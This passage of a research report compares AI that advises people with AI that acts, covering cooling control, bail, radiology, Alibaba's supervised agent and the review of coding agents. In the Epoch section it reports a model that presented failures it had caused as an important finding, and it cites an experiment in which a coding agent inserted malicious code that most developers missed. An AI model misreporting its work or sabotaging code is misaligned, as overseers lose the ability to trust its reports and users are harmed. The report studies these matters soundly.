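The cooling system in Google's data centres is the best-known case of a system that first advised operators and later took control. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version, which Google built with the AI company DeepMind. Some neural networks predicted how efficiently the building would use power under different settings. Others predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid settings likely to break operating limits. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out.

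The operators learned from the system's advice, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines could save energy. But they told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings on its own. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the system was by then controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, chose new settings and sent them to the building's control system, which checked them again before applying them.

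Evans and Gao report a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy under advice. Under direct control, the saving began at 12 percent and rose to about 30 percent over nine months. This does not show that the system did worse once Google let it act, because the two figures measure different things:

- **The measure.** The 40 percent refers to the energy used for cooling. The figures for direct control refer to the energy used per unit of cooling delivered. If a plant uses 20 percent less energy per unit and also delivers 10 percent less cooling, its total energy use falls by 28 percent.
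- **The baseline.** Evans and Gao tested the advisory system by turning its recommendations on and off at one data centre. Gamble and Gao compared direct control with past performance. If operators were already using lessons from the advice during that earlier period, the comparison would miss part of what the AI had contributed.
- **The freedom to choose.** Google deliberately restricted the controlling system to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

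The evidence for the advisory result is also weak. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40 percent claim because it was not peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it. Evans and Gao illustrate their test with a single "typical day".

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on direct control. The researchers tested a system similar to Google's on the cooling plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to better results. The AI and the existing automatic controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each changeover and compared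 hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling needs. The AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well as the existing controller.

These savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is much fairer. Engineers had tuned the existing controllers before the test, so savings against an average plant might be larger. The AI saved less in hot weather, perhaps because the machines were already running near full capacity, which left it few choices.

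Later results from data centres fall in a similar range. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that supply fans used 20 percent less energy and water use fell by 4 percent in one pilot region. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned controller in a working data centre. None of these studies compares direct control by an AI with operators following the same AI's advice. They show that automatic control can save energy, but not how much of the saving operators could achieve by hand.

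### Which tasks favour acting

In cars and homes, information alone brought a useful part of the benefit of automation. Warnings reduced crashes by about a third as much as automatic braking did, and price information achieved 27 to 45 percent of the thermostats' effect. People missed the rest for different reasons. A driver may have only a second or two to respond. The households had at least two hours' notice, but they would have had to keep adjusting the temperature for small rewards. In Ontario, automation saved each household about 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

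Frequent adjustments quickly use up an operator's time, even when each one is easy. The system that Luo and colleagues tested chose new values for up to 12 settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent two minutes checking and applying each recommendation would need more than nine and a half hours a day. Insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes poses a similar problem. Patients who use only a glucose sensor have to manage each dose themselves. A closed-loop system connects the sensor to an insulin pump and can adjust the dose every few minutes, even while the patient sleeps.

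It is easier to let a system act when its goal is clear, because engineers can measure whether it is achieving that goal. Using less energy to cool a building while keeping the temperature within limits is a clear goal, but the limits can be difficult to state. Luo and colleagues needed 59 restrictions on what their system could do and 24 on the conditions it could allow. Building managers could recognise bad situations but struggled to list them all in advance, and some combinations of their rules left the system with no permitted action. The researchers also did not let the system choose the order in which the chillers took turns, because the effects of that decision lasted for weeks rather than minutes.

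A system's mistakes do less harm when its actions are limited and can be reversed. An automatic thermostat that changes the setting by a few degrees can make a room uncomfortable, but the resident can change it back. Operators at Google's data centers can take back control of the cooling at any time, and it then returns smoothly to its ordinary rules. Unnecessary braking is harder to undo if the car behind is close, so a collision system needs to be right more often before it is allowed to act.

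The person may still have information the system lacks, as in the judgement tasks where human filtering of advice matters most. For instance, a resident knows whether the room feels too warm. An automatic thermostat with an override lets the resident act only when the temperature bothers them, whereas price information alone requires them to act every time electricity becomes expensive.

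## In tasks of judgement, does a person shown the AI's answer beat the AI alone?

When the AI is better at the task than the person, a person shown its answer usually does not beat the AI alone. People who see an AI's answer tend to decide better than people without it, but they also reject some of its correct answers. When the person is better at the task, the person and AI together often beat either one alone.

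### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and people working with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g:

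g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ is the average score of the combination, M₂ is the average score it is compared with, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

| Combination of person and AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
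|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where they beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On the same test, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone, but about 2 points lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

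In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let the person and the AI divide the work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive (g = 0.22), but too uncertain to establish a gain.

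Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Individual results varied widely, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one workplace. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its AI would do better alone. AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so more tasks probably now belong in the last row of the table, where adding a person made the result worse.

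### How advice can help people and still lose to the AI

When the person and the AI would give the same answer, advice changes little. The result depends on the cases where only one of them is right. Let A be the share of cases that only the AI would get right, and H the share that only the person would get right. Let f be how often the person follows the AI in the first kind of case, and k how often the person keeps their own answer in the second. Then

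gain over the person alone = A × f − H × (1 − k),

gain over the AI alone = H × k − A × (1 − f).

In the averages from *Beyond AI advice*, described earlier, people resisted wrong advice in about 10 percent of all cases and turned down correct advice in about 14 percent. If their own answers were right whenever the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points with the advice but was still about 3.5 points below the AI's.

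If there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person shown the AI's answer beats the AI alone only when more than half of their overrides are correct. In this example, about 43 percent were correct.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone again 73 percent and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

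Part of the pattern would appear even if people used advice the same way in both tasks. The shares in the table below are invented, but they match the gaps in accuracy between people and AI in the two tasks. In both rows, people follow the AI's advice in half of the cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own answer in 80 percent of the cases where only they are right.

| | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Gain over the person alone | Gain over the AI alone |
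|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better by 18 points | 25% | 7% | +11.1 points | −6.9 points |
| Person better by 8 points | 9% | 17% | +1.1 points | +9.1 points |

With the same habits, people shown the AI's answer do worse than the AI alone in the first row, and better than either the AI or people alone in the second. This is because people who are less accurate on their own have fewer chances to override the AI correctly. But these habits could not have produced the full 9-point gain over people alone in the bird task. With them, the gain would have been only about 4 points even if the AI had been right about every bird that people got wrong. The participants must have used the advice more selectively in that task, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspect.

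### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn which of the AI's answers to reject if nobody tells them which answers were correct. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

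The person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak.

Feedback made a larger difference when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though the interval included zero (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps only if people can find out how reliable the AI is. Otherwise it may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

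None of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues found more direct evidence in three studies with records of each case. People in those studies gradually agreed more with a better-performing AI, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

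Many workplaces cannot supply this feedback. A radiologist may never hear what became of a patient, and a judge who demands cash bail cannot find out how the person would have behaved without it. An engineer, by contrast, usually learns within hours whether the suggested cause of an outage was right. The experiments without feedback may therefore be a fair guide to some professions, even if they underestimate what people could achieve in others.

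### One model as adviser, coach and delegate

In the trading game described earlier, Zhu and colleagues had 243 people each use the same language model in three roles. When asked which they would use again, 44 percent chose the Advisor, whose recommendations they could change, and 19 percent chose the Delegate, which made their moves for them. The Coach was chosen by 15 percent, and 21 percent wanted no AI. Many of those who preferred the Advisor mentioned control. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately not told the players that the model traded better than people did.

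Groups gained most when they had the Delegate. Groups in the earlier experiment without AI achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain from trade. The table shows the change from that figure, how often players used the AI to make an offer, and the traders' average joint gain from each accepted offer.

| Role | Change in group's gain | Offers made with the AI | Joint gain per trade, offer made with AI | Joint gain per trade, offer made by hand |
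|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 55% | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 43% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 49% | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it lost significance after correction for testing three roles (p = 0.10). These tests compare each role with the earlier groups, not with the other roles.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. After hearing from the Coach, only 31 percent changed the offer they had drafted. When the Coach commented on whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96 percent of the time. On their own, people favoured small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but miss out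 on possible gains.

People evidently did filter the advice, but this explains little of the gap between Advisor and Delegate. AI-assisted offers led to 158 accepted trades in games with the Advisor and 160 in games with the Delegate, with nearly the same gain per trade. Multiplying the number of trades by the average gain puts the Delegate games about 179 units ahead. Only about 21 of those units came from AI-assisted offers, and the other 158 came from offers that players made by hand, which were more numerous and more valuable when the Delegate was available.

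Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved everyone's trading. But the Advisor added about as many good trades to the game without the same effect. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that skilled players chose to trade by hand when the alternative was the Delegate, which would make the offers made by hand look better without raising the group's total. The group result is uncertain enough that chance could also explain some of the difference.

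The Delegate games also combined people and AI, since players made about half their offers themselves. Groups of people with the Delegate achieved about 0.62 of the possible gain, compared with 0.595 in a simulation where the model played all three positions, so there is no sign that removing the people would have helped.

Players in a chip game also lack some of the reasons for caution that negotiators have elsewhere. The players met once, under pseudonyms, and did not know when an offer came from an AI. In a lasting business relationship, an even swap may earn trust worth more than the gain it gives up. Someone who negotiates for an employer may also have to answer for a bad deal the AI made.

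### A judge with a risk score

The Dane County bail experiment, described earlier, tested a judge whose decisions had real consequences. The formula's recommendation relied on risk scores that draw on the arrested person's age and criminal history. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

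The formula's recommendation did influence the judge. When the formula favoured cash, the judge released the person on a signature in 57 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 48 percent after seeing it. Yet overall, the judge demanded cash in roughly 25 percent of cases with or without the recommendation. The recommendation changed who had to deposit money more than how many people had to, and on balance the changes did not correct mistakes.

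Following the formula automatically would have required cash bail in about 36 percent of cases. It would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have committed a new crime than the judge did, without clearly preventing more new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, a language model now far behind the best, decide each case from the same facts. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and more often required cash bail unnecessarily.

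Whether the data show that the judge beats the formula depends on ℓ, the weight given to an unnecessary demand for cash relative to a release that goes wrong. For new crimes of any kind, the judge is shown to be better once ℓ reaches 1.78. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Below these thresholds the data do not show which is better, and the formula is not shown to be better at any value between 0.01 and 100. If both errors count equally (ℓ = 1), the judge is clearly ahead only on violent crime, although the paper's summary also includes missed court dates.

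The judge may have done better than the formula on violent crime more because of leniency than because of insight. Only about 5 percent of cases involved a new violent crime, so most demands for cash count as errors by this measure, and the formula demanded cash more often than the judge did. Releasing everyone on a signature would also beat the judge, as long as fewer than half of those who faced cash bail would have committed a violent crime. A formula with a higher threshold for recommending cash might also have done better. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to let this formula decide, but it does not show that the judge knew something the scores had missed.

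Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only for people who have fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, and who also have a warning for violence. This rule would lower the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point. All these figures come from interim data covering around 40 percent of the cases in the trial, but they fit the wider evidence from courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

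### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals have useful information that the AI lacks. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but could not use the history.

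Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. In the main results, which cover two broad kinds of abnormality, when one patient had the condition and another did not, the AI gave the patient with the condition the higher probability 85 percent of the time. This made it more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

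When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and were about 4 percent slower. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict. Since the AI's advice brought no average gain in accuracy, most of these radiologists would still have matched the specialists more closely by adopting the AI's estimate.

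The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. The advice also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been uncertain, and worsened the judgements of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Their model is

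log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's estimate adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was smaller than d). They also double-counted, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came largely from the same X-ray.

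Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a shadow that multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 9, or 36 percent. The AI has detected the same shadow and reports evidence of the same strength. Its report adds no new information, so the answer should stay at 36 percent. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies by five again and arrives at 74 percent. A radiologist who gives the report only half its weight (b = 0.5) arrives at 55 percent, and still wrongly concludes that the patient is more likely than not to have the condition.

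If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, their judgement would move in the right direction but not far enough, and every decision that changed would improve. Correct advice can make a good decision worse because radiologists also double count. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's estimate or to the AI alone. This is a form of selective automation, which a later section compares with other arrangements.

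This experiment's results may not generalise far. The radiologists read old cases with no patient waiting, although they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the same X-rays. The AI came from a 2019 research project. It was also at a disadvantage because the specialists who set the standard had seen the clinical history, so its lead over most radiologists is more impressive than it looks.

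### Does the AI lack what people know?

Defenders of human decisions often object that such results come from laboratory tasks, which leave out things people know and the AI does not. The objection is fair for many experiments. For example, a paid volunteer who sees the same hotel review as the AI has little to add. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI at work.

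The radiology experiment supports the first half of the reply. The history improved the radiologists' estimates, and among patients the AI had given similar probabilities, radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. On the measure where the AI scored 85 percent, an ideal combination of its estimate and a radiologist's would have scored 88 percent, so human judgement could have added only about three points.

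The evidence gives less support to the second half of the reply. The participants were professionals reading real cases, and giving them the history did not make the AI's advice noticeably more useful. Having extra information is a reason to keep a person involved, but the person may not combine it well with the AI's answer. An organisation may get more from the information by giving it to the AI. The 2019 model could not use clinical notes, partly because privacy rules made them hard to collect for training. Current language models can read them, so the person's only extra information would be what nobody has written down.

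An AI that is more accurate than the person and sees the same evidence will usually do better alone than a person shown its answer, especially if people never learn which of their overrides were right. The case for showing a person the AI's answer is strongest where people are already better than the AI, as in the bird task. A person who is less accurate than the AI can also improve on it if they know a specific fact that identifies its mistakes.

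Suppose an engineer is less accurate than the AI at naming the cause of an alert, but knows about planned maintenance that the AI has no record of. In 5 percent of alerts, the maintenance is the true cause and the AI is wrong. If the engineer overrides the AI only in those cases, the two together are 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. If the engineer also overrides it on a hunch in another 10 percent of alerts, and is right in 3 out of 10 of them while the AI is right in the other 7, those overrides lose 4 points and reduce the advantage to 1 point.

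## How well do autonomous agents perform under human supervision?

Supervised agents can finish routine work faster than people, but supervisors miss many of the agents' mistakes and sometimes step in too late to repair the damage. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from Alibaba, which let an agent handle some customer service chats while workers watched.

### Alibaba's trial

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on Alibaba's Taobao platform in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 text chats. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent in some of their chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The researchers, one of whom works for Alibaba, compared how the two groups' results changed.

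A simple chatbot dealt with what it could before any chat reached a worker. Alibaba then separated the remaining chats about standard problems, which the agent could handle, from the rest. Standard problems made up about 6 percent of chats. The agent ran on a large language model. It used the customer's orders and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied Alibaba's written procedure.

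A human worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could follow it live and take over at any time. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, so Alibaba also used two programs to detect problems. One scanned the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities. If either found a problem, the system passed the chat to the worker, who finished it. In one example, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598, and the agent replied that the refund had gone through correctly. The worker who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and arranged to refund that too.

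The table shows the estimated effect of giving a worker the agent. A repeat contact is when a customer comes back with the same problem within seven days, which happened after 43 percent of all chats.

| Chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, handled by the agent with a supervisor | −15% | +2.3 points, not significant | −0.41 |
| Other, handled by workers | −2% | No clear change | +0.09 |
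| All | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |

The agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. The 95 percent confidence interval for repeat contacts in standard chats runs from about 1 point fewer to 5 points more. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

Workers with the agent gave better service in the chats they handled themselves. They had as many chats open as before but switched away from these customers less often, presumably because the agent was handling some of the others. Pay may also have contributed, since workers could earn a quality bonus on ordinary chats but were paid for standard chats by the number completed.

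The average rating held up only because the agent handled so few chats. If both effects on ratings stayed the same as the agent's share s grew, the average would start to fall when

0.41 × s > 0.09 × (1 − s),

or once the agent handled about 18 percent of chats. The true figure could be higher, since workers with fewer chats of their own might improve further.

### When taking over worked

To find out which interventions succeeded, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers in the control group had handled from the start. They matched them on features such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings. Wang and colleagues estimated the changes in length on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them to ordinary percentages. (Their coefficient of −0.646 for chats without a takeover means that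 those chats were 48 percent shorter, not 64.6 percent.)

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System handed over a request the agent couldn't deal with | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| System handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
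| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent reached a technical limit, though this took longer than handling it from the start. These handovers usually came early, while the customer was still fairly calm. The alarm for customer frustration tended to go off late, after several fruitless exchanges.

Workers also put less effort into chats they took over late, when the customer was already frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and took the initiative in 44 percent of them, compared with 58 percent after a technical handover. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats that seemed impossible to save. However, the difference in messages is small, and a worker who joins late may have fewer questions left to ask.

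The matching also makes these takeovers look worse than they were. Wang and colleagues matched customers using only what was known when the chat began, when nobody can tell who will become angry. They therefore compared customers who did become angry with customers who began in a similar mood, most of whom probably stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have been just as angry with a human.

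Customers rated chats that nobody took over 0.86 points lower, even though the bias should favour the agent here, because these chats went smoothly enough to raise no alarm. If each fall in rating is multiplied by its share of chats, these uninterrupted chats account for roughly two-thirds of the agent's total loss in ratings, and chats with frustrated customers account for less than a fifth. Having humans take over sooner would therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated rather than what it did for them.

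Wang and colleagues propose dedicated supervisors, which the trial did not test. These supervisors might take over sooner but could lose touch with ordinary service work.

These results are not fairly comparable with those of Alibaba's earlier trial, in which an assistant drafted replies for workers and the average rating rose slightly. The assistant helped recently hired workers with many kinds of problem, while the agent handled only standard ones. The trials also took place months apart and used different models. To compare informing with acting fairly, Alibaba would have to assign the same kind of chat at random to an assisted worker or a supervised agent.

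### Catching defects in a coding agent's work

Faulty code can look sound. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers caught a coding agent's mistakes. Each programmer completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote code directly into the file, and the programmers could inspect, test and change it. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functions.

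Each round had three tasks. The agent's code was correct in one, had a defect but passed the checks in another, and failed the checks in the third, with a comment explaining the fault. The order of these outcomes varied between programmers. The programmers saw their results after the first round.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. An employer therefore couldn't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which code needs a second look.

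Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code added up customers' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example did not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, though in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

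Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so the difference does not prove that longer reviews find more defects. Skill seemed to help, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, but these groups were small. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

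A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Detection rates for individual defects ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the 39 percent figure is not a general detection rate. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than most people would tolerate at work, and reviewers might check less when mistakes are rarer. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

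Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to catch. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent did not notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted it.

### Errors and review in real projects

Software projects keep public records of what happens to work that agents submit. An agent proposes a change in a pull request, which someone reviews before merging it into the shared code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with a matched set from people, covering December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reversed 6.1 percent of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. Code from the five agents together was also less likely than human code to contain patterns that suggest a security weakness.

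These results are better than one might expect from the laboratory experiment, but reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Developers may also give agents simpler work.

Waiting for review can use up the time an agent saves. In the same records, half of the pull requests by Anthropic's Claude Code waited more than 12.6 hours for a first human review. If an agent makes a change in ten minutes that would take a person two hours, but the change then waits until the next day, users may get it no sooner.

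Human approval is weak evidence that an agent's work is good. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 cases in which agents tried to make software run faster. Projects merged 57 percent of the fixes they decided on. Acceptance depended more on the project's past experience with the agent than on what the fix contained, and a merge did not show that the software had become faster. Qi and colleagues ran 23 of the rejected fixes and confirmed the claimed improvement in 6, so reviewers had also rejected some fixes that worked.

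#### Current models on Epoch AI's own work

Coding records from early 2025 cover models that are now old. The research group Epoch AI tests recent models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. Its October 2026 test gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

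A person still had to find and correct each fault, so that score does not mean that the models saved 65 percent of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a supervisor who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

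In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). However, Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step.

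Agents are also improving quickly at freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent when the test first appeared. On the other projects, a person would still have to improve or redo the work.

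### Counting the net gain

People often overestimate how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. The tools made them 19 percent slower, mainly because of the time they spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the code. Afterwards the developers still believed they had saved 20 percent of their time. Today's agents are far more capable, so the slowdown itself is mostly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure time savings instead of asking people to estimate them.

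The net gain from giving a task to a supervised agent is

net gain = H − S − R − q × c × W − [q × (1 − c) − e] × L.

H is the time a person would need to do the task, S is the time to instruct the agent, and R is the time to review its work. The agent makes a serious error in a share q of tasks. The reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and each caught error takes time W to fix. L is the harm from each missed error, expressed as working time. A person working alone would let an error through in a share e of tasks.

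Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and five minutes to explain to an agent. The agent makes a serious error in 20 percent of tasks, and each caught error takes 30 minutes to fix. People working alone let errors through in 5 percent of tasks. The table shows the average net gain per task for two kinds of review. The lower detection rate comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and all the other figures are invented.

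| Review | Escaped error costs 3 hours | Escaped error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, catches 39% of errors | 30 minutes | About zero |
| 20 minutes, catches 70% of errors | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |

The agent appears to save 45 minutes if we count only the time for instructions and the shorter review. Rework and escaped errors reduce this saving to 30 minutes if the errors are fairly minor, and eliminate it if they are serious. The longer review is worthwhile only when errors are serious.

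The time a person has for review limits how many tasks they can supervise, however many agents are running. If each task needs 15 minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most four an hour. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. They also tested a dashboard that helped 16 developers plan work for several agents and see which ones needed attention. With the dashboard, developers completed tickets (small assigned tasks) at a 63 percent higher rate than with their usual tools, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The study did not establish whether they caught more errors.

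Google has not published the figures needed to calculate the net gain from AI Operator, its agent that handles minor incidents without approval. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator applies a remedy, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it cannot find the cause, it calls an engineer and passes on its findings. Engineers can halt all such agents at once.

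AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Google compares its actions with what experts would ideally have done. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report reductions of 10 and 44 percent in time to mitigate for two tools that mainly inform engineers, but they don't report AI Operator's success rate or how much time it saves. The agent may still save time. Google could measure this by randomly assigning minor incidents either to AI Operator or to engineers who see its diagnosis, and counting the time engineers spend on supervision and failed remedies in both groups.

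## How do operators' attention and skill change with long use?

Operators who get many alerts, especially repeated ones, tend to act on a smaller share of them, and people who rely on automation often do worse when it fails. It is less clear whether AI that only informs also reduces its users' skill. One study of doctors found a loss of skill, and two others did not. Most of the trials described so far were too short to show whether it does. Alibaba tested its drafting assistant for four weeks, and the security analysts in the Cloud Security Alliance's trial handled two alerts each.

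### Alert fatigue

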